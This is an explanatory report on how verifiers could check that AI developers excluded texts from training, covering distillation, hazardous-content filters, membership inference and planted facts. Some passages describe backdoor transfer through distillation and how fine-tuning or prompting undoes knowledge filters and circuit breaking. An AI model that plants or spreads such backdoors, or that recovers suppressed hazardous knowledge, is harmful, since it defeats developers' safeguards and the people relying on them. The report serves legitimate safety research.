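Mansurov and colleagues tested text more directly. They trained a Qwen teacher on a set of difficult science questions that included the test questions, had it write number sequences or answers to general questions, and trained a smaller Qwen student on those. The student trained on number sequences scored 29.80% on the test questions, compared with 28.28% for a student whose teacher had never seen those questions, a difference of three questions out of 198. With answers to general questions, the two students scored 31.31% and 26.26%,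 a difference of ten questions. Guessing gives 25%, and most settings had only one training run. Gains this small could be due to chance or to the student getting slightly better at the multiple-choice format.

None of these experiments shows a student learning a specific fact, such as the date a bridge opened, from sampled text that does not state it. The formula for subliminal learning suggests why this would be difficult. A preference for owls may slightly change a model's output on almost any text, but a date affects few outputs that are not about the bridge, so J(x)Δ would be close to zero for text on other subjects.

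Experiments with backdoors (behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger) support this explanation. Mansurov and colleagues trained teachers to refuse any request that contained certain words. Students trained on the teachers' text refused 1.72% of such requests, no more than untrained models did (2.19%), while students trained on the teachers' probabilities refused up to 85.5%.

Training on more text may partly make up for not having the teacher's probabilities. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt included a woman's name. A student model trained on the teacher's number sequences began to do the same after about 3.4 million examples, and at its peak answered 17.0% of such prompts in French. A student trained with the teacher's probabilities reached 23.5% after 90,000 examples. Developers now train on billions of synthetic texts,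 so these small experiments do not rule out facts passing this way too. However, the text often comes from a model whose starting weights differ from the student's, which makes such transfer less likely.

### Evidence of undeclared distillation

If a developer does not declare its teacher model, that model's provider may have evidence in its usage logs. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. In September, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation. Later that month, OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot, as Ruberry reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). EconoTimes notes in *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) that these disclosures do not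 measure how much Chinese AI depends on distillation.

Some of the accusations are disputed. After Anthropic accused Alibaba in June, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), a report in China's state-run Global Times, quoted an expert who attributed the charge to anxiety about losing technological dominance. An outside verifier would find it hard to settle such a dispute, because the provider holds the logs and competes with the company it accuses. Logs are also evidence only that somebody requested the text, not that anybody trained on it. They miss conversations that a developer buys from third parties, a route that *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes as elusive. If the teacher is an open-weight model, the developer can run it on its own machines, and no provider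 has logs.

A student may also carry traces of its teacher's style. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) compares a model with an earlier version of itself and measures how much more strongly the later version favours each candidate teacher's outputs. The teacher with the most consistent lead is the most likely source. Detection without an earlier version is "quite difficult", according to the paper, and its method covers only the simple case of one teacher in the last stage of training.

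In *Poster*, a preliminary study, Chen and Du (2026) train comparison models instead of relying on an earlier version. Some learn from the teacher's written reasoning and others only from reference answers. The researchers then check which group's ability to predict the teacher's reasoning is closer to the suspect's. With one Qwen teacher and Llama suspects, the test identified every distilled model at a significance level of 0.02, which should mean false alarms for about 2% of independent models.

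Providers can make detection easier by preparing their text. A watermark is a slight statistical bias in word choice that a secret key controls, and a student can absorb the bias along with the content. *Watermark Basins* (2026) reports a test that caught 96–100% of distilled models for every teacher tried, at a threshold that would wrongly flag about one in 20 models that weren't distilled. At a threshold of one in 1,000, it caught 45% in one setting, compared with 1.3% for an earlier method. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) goes further with a method that uses a stand-in model to predict how word choices will affect a future student, and chooses words accordingly.

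These methods can help a verifier identify a hidden teacher, but a positive result does not show whether the student learned anything from excluded text. For example, a teacher trained on the Arven report could have taught the student only cooking and grammar.

### The teacher's own training data

Neither declaring the student's dataset nor keeping a complete provenance record reveals what the teacher trained on. The K2 Team could list every web document it gave GPT-OSS to rewrite, but not the documents OpenAI used to train GPT-OSS.

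In logit-based distillation, the declared texts may contain nothing the teacher wrote, so a verifier could read all of them without seeing the teacher's contribution. In the version that Tang and colleagues studied alongside number sequences, the student continues ordinary documents itself, and the teacher supplies only its probabilities for each next token. To repeat a segment of this training, as Choi and colleagues' protocol requires, the verifier would need the teacher's weights or a stored copy of its probabilities. The student writes its text during training, so the text also cannot determine the random seed in advance, the same problem that led Choi and colleagues to leave out reinforcement learning.

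A promise of exclusion could extend to every model whose text or probabilities helped train the student. The verifier would then have to check the teacher's training data and that of any model used to train the teacher. This is feasible when one company trained all of these models and kept its records. A developer that uses another company's model usually has no access to that company's records.

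Testing the teacher directly is more practical, and Gisler and colleagues suggest this for unwanted traits. A verifier could ask the teacher about the Arven bridge. If the teacher can't answer, even after an attempt to recover hidden knowledge, it is unlikely to have taught the student anything about the bridge. If it can answer, the verifier has a reason to search the teacher's output for those facts and to question the student. For a rule that excludes scientific papers, this test may flag most capable teachers, since they could have learned the answers from other sources.

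## Filters that remove weapons-related text by its content

A developer who removes all text on a hazardous subject does not need to trace each rewrite to its source. A rewrite of an excluded virology paper is still about virology, so a filter that recognises the subject could catch it without comparing it with the original. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues and a team at Anthropic each tested such filters by training models on the text that remained.

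### A term list followed by a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues started with 24,453 papers from the makers of WMDP-Bio, chosen as a harmless stand-in for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They had a language model extract specialist terms from 15,231 of these papers, and kept 6,178 that were much more common there than in general biology papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, went straight into the training data.

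The rest can go to a classifier, a small language model that estimates the probability that a text contains the unwanted knowledge. The researchers trained it on 198,184 labelled documents. It scores long documents in chunks and rejects the whole document if any chunk exceeds 0.0105, or about 1%, a threshold low enough to remove even slightly suspicious documents.

The strong filter skips the classifier and removes every document that the term list flags. The weak filter does the same in the main training stage of 500 billion tokens, but uses the classifier in a final stage of 50 billion tokens. In that final stage, it removed 4.96% of the documents, while the strong filter removed 9.36%. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on each version of the data.

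| Filter | WMDP-Bio, options shown | WMDP-Bio, answers scored separately | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Classifier in both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |

Guessing gives 25%. The second column shows scores based on the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, so it could not compare the options. All the filters brought this score close to 25% and only slightly reduced the model's general knowledge. Running the classifier in both stages added 0.83% to the training computation and took about a day and a half on 80 high-end processors.

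The filters also removed plenty of harmless text. For example, the weak filter rejected a news item about oil prices during the Covid pandemic and an encyclopedia entry on a cancelled basketball tournament.

To test how long the effect of filtering lasts, the researchers trained the finished models on the hazardous-proxy papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered one. Methods that suppress knowledge after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, since each run took only about 17 hours on two processors. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain than computing time, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

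*DETER* (2026) reports a less reassuring result, in which a filtered model with about a billion parameters could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one after training on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers. The two results are hard to compare because *DETER* measures prediction loss, while O'Brien and colleagues measured correct answers. A model may learn the style of medical papers long before it learns many facts from them.

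Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using hazardous text in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of the proxy papers. They report that the filtered model did little better than guessing when given only the questions, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the abstract. O'Brien, the study's first author, now worries that it painted "a too rosy picture" and argues that filtering alone cannot make open-weight models safe, because anyone can train them further or put the missing text in the prompt (O'Brien, 2026).

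OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of GPT-OSS's training data, according to a model card that Fortune (2025) quotes. If the filter worked, the model learned less about hazardous biology, so it has less to add when it rewrites text to make synthetic data for other developers. But it could presumably still rewrite an excluded paper that a pipeline put in its prompt.

### Anthropic's document scores

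*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of scoring documents for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The cheapest method searched each document for names from a list. The most accurate prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written description of the forbidden content and reached an F1 score of 0.96. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the researchers used a much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, that scored 0.94.

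They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the margin over guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, or by 33%. Scores for general knowledge, prose and code did not drop significantly. By the same calculation, O'Brien and colleagues' weak filter removed half of the margin when the prompt included the answer options, and 84% when it did not. The models, data and questions all differed, so this comparison does not establish which filter is better.

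The filter stopped working when Sonnet was added as a second stage. The model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than the unfiltered model. Chen and colleagues suspect that real training documents differ too much from their test documents, which Claude had written as answers to exam questions. A verifier therefore has reason to doubt that a classifier accurate on artificial examples will be as accurate on real documents. The researchers did not test whether later training would restore the lost knowledge.

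### How well the filters recognise rewrites

A term list matches words, while a trained classifier responds at least partly to meaning. Unlike n-gram matching, a term list ignores word order and needs no source text to compare with, so ordinary rewording affects it less. O'Brien and colleagues had a Llama model rewrite each proxy paper as an article, a lecture and an exam, and added these rewrites to their classifier's training data to prepare it for other forms of the same content.

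The researchers tested the term list on papers and rewrites held out of the training set. The list caught 98.0% of the hazardous documents, about three quarters of which were rewrites. Even if every document it missed was a rewrite, it caught more than 97% of the rewrites. However, the researchers instructed Llama to keep all technical terms in the articles and lectures, so a verifier can't assume the same result for rewrites in general. The paper gives no accuracy figures for the classifier.

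The list's recall, the share of hazardous documents that it flags, rose to 98.2% when the researchers added ordinary web documents to the test. This increase is an artefact, because they added only web documents that the list had already flagged, so it could not miss any of them. They did not measure recall on the real training data because labelling enough of it would have been too difficult.

No published study appears to test a filter for hazardous text on translations, or to report separately how well one recognises paraphrases. Nvidia's screening caught about 80–88% of altered benchmark questions, including translated ones, but it had the original questions to compare them with.

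The closest evidence on other languages comes from classifiers that judge text quality. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports evidence that a classifier trained on several languages learns signs of quality that hold across them. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes its results on transfer between languages as promising. It is unclear whether these results apply to weapons filters, because recognising a hazardous method may depend on finer details than recognising a well-written page does.

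O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier only on English text and suspect that this is why it wrongly flagged translation exercises. A classifier could also miss hazardous text in languages it wasn't trained on, so it needs labelled examples in every language in the data it filters.

In the two-stage design, the classifier runs only on documents that the term list flags, so the filter's overall recall cannot exceed the list's. A verifier looking for rewrites should therefore run the classifier on every document.

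### Removing tokens instead of documents

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered out hazardous passages and kept the rest of each document, using medical text as a harmless stand-in for the hazardous material. A small classifier labelled each token from the text on both sides of it, since a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computing. They then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, either replacing the medical tokens with a placeholder or leaving them visible but not training the models to predict them.

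Replacing medical tokens in the training data left the largest model no better at medical text than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. Deleting whole documents was equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computation. Both methods worked better in larger models.

Token filtering should suit rewrites that occupy only a few sentences of an otherwise harmless document. Models can learn from such fragments. Rathi and Radford cite the example of GPT-2, which picked up some basic French from short phrases in the English documents OpenAI trained it on.

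The method depends heavily on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A stricter threshold could compensate, but it would weaken some of the model's other abilities. They also worry that the trend with model size could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn from the few samples that slip through. Missed rewrites might do more damage than random errors, since they could all contain the same few facts.

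Some researchers want a method that works even when some hazardous documents are missed. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes labelling data accurately at scale as a critical challenge, and favours training a model so that hazardous knowledge collects in weights that the developer can remove. It cites a method of this kind that still worked when only half of the harmful samples had been identified. Anthropic now calls filtering "a blunt instrument" and has also shown that hazardous knowledge can be confined in this way. A developer using such a method would deliberately keep hazardous text in the declared data, so finding it there would not be evidence of a breach. The verifier would have to test whether the removal had worked.

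Developers now filter the training data of some of the strongest open-weight models. In October 2026, Moonshot said it had cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro, as Constantin reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). O'Brien considers the company's own test results fairly weak evidence that this worked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours.

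### Screening a billion documents

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when hazardous documents are rare. Suppose a dataset has a billion documents, of which 100,000 are hazardous. A classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate flags 90,000 of the hazardous documents and misses 10,000. It also flags 1% of the 999.9 million harmless ones, or about 10 million, so fewer than one in 100 flagged documents is hazardous.

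A second, stricter stage can examine only the flagged documents. Suppose it keeps the flag on 95% of the hazardous ones and 1% of the harmless ones. The table also shows the opposite arrangement, in which two classifiers like the first are run on every document and either can flag it. Both calculations assume that the classifiers make independent errors.

| Arrangement | Hazardous, flagged | Hazardous, missed | Harmless, flagged | Hazardous share of flagged documents |
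|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 90,000 | 10,000 | 9,999,000 | 0.9% |
| Second stage checks the flagged documents | 85,500 | 14,500 | 99,990 | 46% |
| Either of two classifiers can flag | 99,000 | 1,000 | 19,898,010 | 0.5% |

The second stage removes 99% of the false alarms but lets through another 4,500 hazardous documents. It makes human review conceivable by leaving far fewer documents to read. At five minutes per document, the reading time falls from about 840,000 hours for everything one classifier flags to about 15,500 hours, or between eight and nine years of full-time work for one person.

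In practice, the errors would not be independent, because one classifier will often wrongly flag the same harmless documents as another. If the second stage kept 10% of the false alarms instead of 1%, a million would remain, and only 8% of the flagged documents would be hazardous.

Developers can tolerate false alarms more easily than verifiers can. A developer who deletes ten million harmless documents loses 1% of the data, much less than O'Brien and colleagues removed without noticeable harm. But a verifier can't accuse a developer of breaking a promise based on flags that are wrong 99 times out of 100.

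A classifier with an overall recall of 90% can still miss half of the rewrites. If 20,000 of the 100,000 hazardous documents are rewrites, a classifier that catches 10,000 of them and all 80,000 other documents has a recall of 90%. To detect this weakness, a verifier has to measure recall on rewrites separately.

### Running an agreed classifier over declared data

Before a check, the developer and the verifier would need to agree on what counts as hazardous, preferably with labelled examples, and then commit to a classifier and a threshold. They could record a hash of the classifier's weights so that neither side could substitute another version. The classifier would then read every declared document, inside a secure cluster if the verifier is not allowed to take the data away. The verifier would receive the number of flagged documents and examine a random sample of them. The result would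 apply only to the declared data, so the verifier would also need evidence that the developer trained on that data.

Running a classifier takes little computation compared with training a model. A classifier needs about two calculations per parameter for each token, while training needs about six. Running a 395-million-parameter classifier, the size O'Brien and colleagues used, on all the training data would therefore add about 1.9% to the computation needed to train a 6.9-billion-parameter model. For a model that uses 400 billion parameters per token, it would add about 0.03%, so a large developer could use a much better classifier even if it needed far more computation.

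If the developer has already filtered the data with the agreed classifier, the check will flag nothing, because the developer has deleted everything that the classifier would flag. This confirms that the developer ran the filter, but the 10,000 documents that the classifier missed are still in the data.

Random sampling would be a slow way to find the documents that the filter missed. They make up about one in 99,000 of the remaining documents, so a sample of 100,000 would contain about one on average. The verifier would do better to read documents that scored just below the threshold, or to run a second classifier that the developer has not seen. If the second classifier has different weaknesses, it may find documents that the first one missed.

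The verifier can also test the classifier on a fresh set of labelled documents. To cover rewrites, the set should contain paraphrases, translations and synthetic texts based on harmless proxy papers, and the verifier should report results separately for each kind and language. The set should resemble real training data as closely as possible, because Anthropic's two-stage filter performed badly outside its artificial test. This testing would also supply the missing figures for recall on rewrites.

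### Testing the finished model

A verifier can also test the finished model's knowledge. The public biology section of the WMDP benchmark has 1,273 questions on subjects such as virology and the history of biological weapons. The answers are harmless, but a model that answers the questions correctly probably contains more information about the surrounding field. As with any knowledge test, the result depends on the language of the questions but not on the wording of the training text.

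The questions are easier to guess than they should be. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gives 46% accuracy, and three language models got at least half of the questions right from the answer options alone. The researchers therefore removed 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly. Their unfiltered model scored 73% on the removed questions and 43% on the rest.

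A model can also score higher without learning anything true. The researchers had Claude rewrite the proxy papers with false information, hoping that training on the false versions would make the filtered models even more ignorant, but it often raised their scores. The researchers suspect the models became familiar enough with biological language to guess better. A gain of a few points after training on suspicious text is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned hazardous information.

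Low scores can be misleading too, because a model may have knowledge that it does not display. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity when it processes hazardous text. A model treated this way did about as badly on WMDP-Bio as the filtered models. But further training on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological weapons quickly undid the effect. The same training did not raise the filtered models' scores.

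A verifier with access to the weights can look for hidden knowledge by training the model on harmless text. If the model's score on a test of that knowledge then jumps, the knowledge was probably already in the weights. A verifier who can only send questions to the model has to rely on varied questions and worked examples in the prompt.

WMDP also tests knowledge of facts rather than practical skill, and a model that scores poorly on it might still be dangerous if it can search the web.

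### When the route matters

Data attribution, which estimates how much each piece of training data contributed to a result, could help show whether a model's knowledge came from an excluded paper, a rewrite or a textbook. *Bergson* (2026), a paper on attribution software, describes a test on O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model. The researchers trained it on 130 million tokens, mostly from the proxy papers, and estimated how much each token had improved its answers to the biology questions. Removing tokens according to these estimates raised the loss on the questions by 0.062, while removing tokens at random raised it by 0.003.

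Because this method looks for influence, it could in principle find an influential rewrite that shares no wording with its source. But it needs the training data, so it can't attribute knowledge to a text that the developer did not declare. This run was also short and used a small, known dataset.

Whether the verifier needs to know the route depends on what the promise is for. An author who objects to the use of a book has a complaint even if the model retains nothing from it. A state that has signed an agreement on training data will want to know whether the other side's declaration is true, whatever the model can do. In both cases, a knowledge test cannot replace a check of the data.

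In deciding whether to release a model, its capabilities matter more than their source. A model that can help someone make a weapon is equally dangerous whether it learned from an excluded paper, a translation or a hundred permitted textbooks. The developer should hold it back or add other safeguards.

The fix, however, depends on where the knowledge came from. If it came from rewrites that the filter missed, the developer can add similar examples to the classifier's training data and filter again. If it came from ordinary textbooks, a better search for rewrites will not help, and the developer would have to remove much more biology text.

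## Tests of whether a model has seen a text, applied to rewrites

A verifier who finds that a model has learned information that appears in an excluded text still has to find out where that information came from. Membership tests answer part of that question, but they check for one particular text. For rewrites, the verifier would need a semantic memorization test, which checks whether a model retains a text's content regardless of how it was worded in the training data. The test would also have to show that the content came from the excluded text and not from another source.

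### What membership tests measure

Most membership tests start from the model's loss on the text, but the loss can also be low because the text is easy to predict, so the tests try to correct for this. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri et al., 2024) compared five tests. One used the loss alone. Of the other four, one subtracted a second model's loss, one divided the loss by the compressed size of the text, one compared the loss with that on slightly altered versions of the text, and one used only the least expected tokens.

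They ran the tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, whose training data are public. They measured the AUC, the same score as the AUROC in Abbas and colleagues' experiment. Guessing gives 0.5, and every test scored below 0.6 except on computer code. One reason is that each text appeared only about once in the huge training collection. Another is that unseen texts are rarely entirely new. On average, more than 30% of the seven-word runs in an unseen Wikipedia passage also occurred somewhere in the training data.

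Earlier studies had reported much better results, and Duan and colleagues suspect that a difference in dates between the seen and unseen texts explains many of them. On Wikipedia, the best test of the largest model had an AUC of 0.58 when the seen and unseen articles came from the same period. The AUC rose to 0.80 when all the unseen articles were newer than the training data, because the test was partly detecting new topics and vocabulary. A verifier who calibrates a test on papers published after the model's training would get similarly misleading results.

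Duan and colleagues also tested slightly reworded training passages. They swapped about 5% of the tokens for words of similar meaning and set each test to flag 10% of unseen texts. The loss test flagged 2.5% of the altered scientific papers and 2.3% of the altered Wikipedia passages. The test with a second model flagged 4.0% and 8.2%. Both tests therefore flagged altered training passages less often than unseen ones. This may be partly because a swapped word often fits its sentence badly, which raises the loss whether or not the model has seen the passage. Comparing them with unseen passages altered in the same way would have been fairer.

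Later results are only modestly better. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tried 18 old and new tests on OLMo 2 models, using seen and unseen texts with similar vocabulary and, where possible, similar dates and quality. The best average AUC was 0.68, reached by both the older test that divides the loss by the size of the compressed text and a recent test that learns from labelled examples. On pretraining data, the better tests reached only about 0.6. The tests worked better on larger models up to 13 billion parameters, but did not improve further on the 32-billion-parameter model. Shi and colleagues also note that most of these tests respond to exact wording rather than meaning.

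### What one exposure leaves behind

These tests might perform poorly because they are crude, or because training on a text once leaves little to detect. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* separated the two explanations by giving the test an almost ideal comparison. The researchers repeated the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining with the official data in the official order, but replaced 0.135% of the tokens with chosen documents. They then compared the resulting model with the released one, which had not seen those documents. They had chosen each inserted document by coin flip from a pair of similar documents.

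For documents inserted once, comparison with the twin gave an AUC of 0.767, but at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, the test caught only 3.8% of the inserted ones. After eight exposures to the same scientific paper, the test caught 79% at that threshold, although that figure comes from only about 100 pairs.

The study also found that scientific papers the researchers had never inserted became easier to predict, by 0.042 in log-probability per token, because the model had trained on other papers like them. Inserting a paper added only another 0.023, so most of an inserted paper's improvement came from training on other papers. If a verifier finds that a model predicts an excluded paper unusually well, the cause could be training on a rewrite, on the paper itself or on a lot of other text from the same field.

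### Near-copies of a planted sequence

Text owners can make membership tests more powerful by planting a unique passage in their work many times. But developers often remove exact repeats from training data, so Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) tested in *Mosaic Memory* whether near-copies also work. They further trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 100 books, each containing its own 100-token sequence and nine near-copies of it.

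When the training data contained ten identical copies of a text, a membership test on that text had an AUC of 0.90. Replacing four tokens in each of nine copies and leaving the original intact lowered the AUC only to 0.87, and replacing 32 tokens lowered it to 0.68. The original alone gave 0.59, so the near-copies evidently helped the model memorize it, even when almost a third of their tokens were different.

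*The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026), a later version of the work, examines whether the model memorizes the shared wording or the shared meaning. It measures each near-copy's effect as a fraction of an exact copy's effect. The table shows the results for GPT-Neo, another model with 1.3 billion parameters.

| Near-copy of the 100-token sequence | Effect relative to an exact copy |
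|---|---|
| 10 tokens replaced with words that fit the context | 0.65 |
| 10 tokens replaced at random | 0.54 |
| 15 tokens replaced with words that fit the context | 0.52 |
| 15 tokens replaced at random | 0.43 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o, sharing 73% of single tokens | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral 7B, sharing 56% | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B, sharing 37% | 0.13 |

A near-copy with 15 random tokens, which garble the meaning, had more effect than any paraphrase. Among the paraphrases, those that shared the most words with the original had the most effect. The researchers conclude that this kind of memory is mainly "syntactic rather than semantic", meaning it depends on shared tokens.

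This conclusion fits the evidence, but the method favours it. A membership test measures how well the model predicts the original's exact tokens, so it may understate what the model has learned from text with different wording, as it would have in Lee and colleagues' experiment with explanations of scientific papers. The mosaic experiments also always included the original sequence in the training data, where it would be missing if a developer had used only rewrites.

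The balance may differ in larger models. The researchers caution that their models were small and that they planted the sequences after the main pretraining. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, report that texts with the same meaning, such as translations, act more like exact duplicates as models become more capable. If this extends to what membership tests measure, rewrites may be easier to detect in today's largest models than in the mosaic experiments' models.

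### False alarms from related texts

Near-copies can also make a membership test flag a text that the developer never used. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, tested this with news articles published in several slightly different versions. They further trained many copies of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on different selections of articles, and set the test's threshold at a level meant to flag 1% of unseen articles. When a near-copy was in the training data but the article itself was not, the test flagged the article 99.7% of the time.

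Paraphrases that shared almost no wording with the articles had a much smaller effect, and the test flagged 10% of the absent articles at a threshold meant to flag 5%. But in another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2 for several passes on news paraphrases that also shared almost no wording with the originals. Scores on the absent originals revealed the paraphrases' presence with an AUC of 0.89. A membership test can therefore respond to rewrites if the model trains on them heavily enough, but calibrating the test required many comparison models whose training data the researchers controlled.

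Liu and colleagues advise auditors who cannot rule out near-copies to report that the model was exposed to the content, without judging whether it saw the exact text. That finding may be too vague to support a copyright claim about one edition of an article. It could be what a verifier needs to check a promise that also excludes rewrites, provided that the related text derives from the excluded text.

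A negative result is less useful. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* that membership tests weaken when a model is fine-tuned on paraphrases, even though the model retains the content. Given this finding and the 3.8% detection rate for documents inserted once, a verifier should not treat a negative result as evidence that the developer kept its promise.

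### Planted facts

Instead of a passage, the owner of a protected text can plant an invented fact that the model could not learn from any other source, and the verifier can later ask the model about it. Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, invented a dish called Heritage Pie. They drew its country of origin, meat, vegetable and fruit at random from lists of plausible options, and got Argentina, pheasant, okra and papaya. They then had a language model write many different documents about the pie.

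To test a trained model, they compared its loss on the planted statement with its losses on 1,000 control statements, such as that the pie comes from France:

z = (loss on the planted statement − mean loss on the controls) ÷ standard deviation of the controls

Suppose the controls have a mean loss of 4.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the planted statement has a loss of 1.3. Then z is −5.4, far below Cui and colleagues' threshold of −1.7 for significance at the 5% level.

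For their most realistic test, they trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo further on 100 million tokens of ordinary text and 1,000 documents about the pie. The z-score was −5.37, and it was still −4.6 after another round of training on general-knowledge questions. The model also answered plain questions about the pie correctly 76.5% of the time, so a verifier wouldn't need access to its word probabilities.

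The model also learned the facts from varied wording. Cui and colleagues used smaller models trained from scratch to compare identical copies, paraphrases, separately written documents, and documents in styles ranging from news reports to forum discussions. More variety weakened the models' memory of the facts when there were few documents, but the differences became small as the number of documents grew. The questions depend only on the facts, so the verifier does not need to know how the training data worded them, as they would for a membership test.

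These results depend on a large amount of planted text. The 1,000 documents were each about 500 tokens long, so roughly 0.5% of the added training text was about the pie. In the smaller models, the memory weakened as the researchers added more ordinary text. A fact planted once in a single report would probably leave no measurable trace in a model trained on trillions of tokens. A trace would be more likely if the owner planted the fact in many documents, or if the developer's own pipeline turned the report into hundreds of synthetic texts that all kept it.

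It is uncertain whether those texts would keep the planted fact. Cui and colleagues told the language model to write about the pie, but a model summarising a report on a bridge might well leave out a pie or correct a detail that looked wrong. A model's failure to recall a planted fact is therefore weak evidence that its developer avoided rewrites.

### Why an owner must plant facts before publication

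Recall of a planted fact is strong evidence because the verifier can calculate the false alarm rate. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) explains that this calculation is valid only if the owner chooses the planted item at random before the developer collects the text. If the owner draws one country from a list of 50, a model that never saw the text has a 1 in 50 chance of ranking that country first, even if it tends to guess some countries more than others. With four independent draws from lists of 50, the chance that it ranks the planted item first every time is 1 in 6.25 million.

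No such calculation is possible for facts already in a published text. The Arven bridge's opening year was not drawn at random from a list, and a model might assign a higher probability to 1931 because many bridges opened around that time, or because its training data included a railway history.

Adding a planted fact to a new edition of the report would not solve this problem, because the developer may have collected the old edition, which lacks the fact and may still be on other websites. Recalling the fact would show that a model had been exposed to the new edition, but failing to recall it would not show whether the model had seen the old one. Most papers that anyone would want to exclude today have circulated for years, so planted facts can mainly protect future texts.

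They also have the drawback of putting false statements into a text that people may rely on. Cui and colleagues suggest hiding them on web pages so that only automated collectors pick them up. That might suit a news site, but an invented result in a scientific paper could mislead anyone who reads the same file that the collector picks up.

### From recall to source

For texts already in circulation, the verifier has to ask about real facts, and a model can answer correctly without having been trained on the excluded text or any rewrite of it. Tests of hazardous knowledge have the same limitation, as does the memorization score that Choi and colleagues track across checkpoints. Yao and colleagues' test for translated exam questions partly avoids it, but only because an exam has a fixed list of answers.

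How much a correct answer proves depends mainly on how often models recall the fact without having seen a rewrite. Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 5% chance that a developer trained on rewrites of the Arven report, and asks for the bridge's load limit. A model trained on the rewrites gives the right answer 90% of the time. The probability that a model with the right answer was trained on them is

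p × s ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the 5% prior probability, s is the 90% sensitivity, and f is the false alarm rate, the share of unexposed models that also answer correctly. The table applies this to 2,000 imaginary models, of which 100 were trained on the rewrites.

| False alarm rate | Exposed models that answer correctly | Unexposed models that answer correctly | Probability of exposure after a correct answer |
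|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 90 | 760 | 11% |
| 10% | 90 | 190 | 32% |
| 1% | 90 | 19 | 83% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 2 | 98% |

If several engineering handbooks give the load limit, a model that hasn't seen the excluded text might realistically have a 40% chance of answering correctly, and a correct answer raises the probability of exposure only from 5% to 11%. The same answer is good evidence of exposure if almost nobody else published the figure.

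Even with the 40% rate, a wrong answer lowers the probability of exposure to about 0.9%, because the models that answer wrongly would include 1,140 unexposed models and only 10 of the 100 exposed ones. But this depends on the 90% sensitivity. A wrong answer would mean much less if the rewrites left out the load limit, or if the developer had suppressed the knowledge after training.

Low sensitivity also makes a positive result less reliable. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, the comparison with the twin had a false alarm rate of only 1%, but it caught just 3.8% of the inserted documents. At the same 5% prior, a flagged document would have only a 17% chance of having been in the training data.

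### Comparison models

The most direct way to estimate the false alarm rate is to ask the same question of models that were certainly not trained on the excluded text or its rewrites. These include models trained before the report existed and models whose public training data someone has searched for the report's content without finding it. However, an older model may be too weak to have learned the fact from any source, which would make the false alarm rate look lower than it is for the model under test.

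Establishing a low rate also takes many models. If none of n unexposed models answers correctly, the verifier can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Confirming a rate below 1% would therefore take about 300 independent models comparable to the one under test, far more than anyone has. Most developers also collect text from the same web, so their models tend to learn the same facts and are not fully independent.

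One well-chosen comparison model can be more useful than many loosely similar ones. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* replaced the twin with another official run that had seen the same ordinary data in a different order, and kept 92% of the twin's advantage over guessing. An earlier checkpoint from before the last stage of training was much less useful, with an AUC of 0.603.

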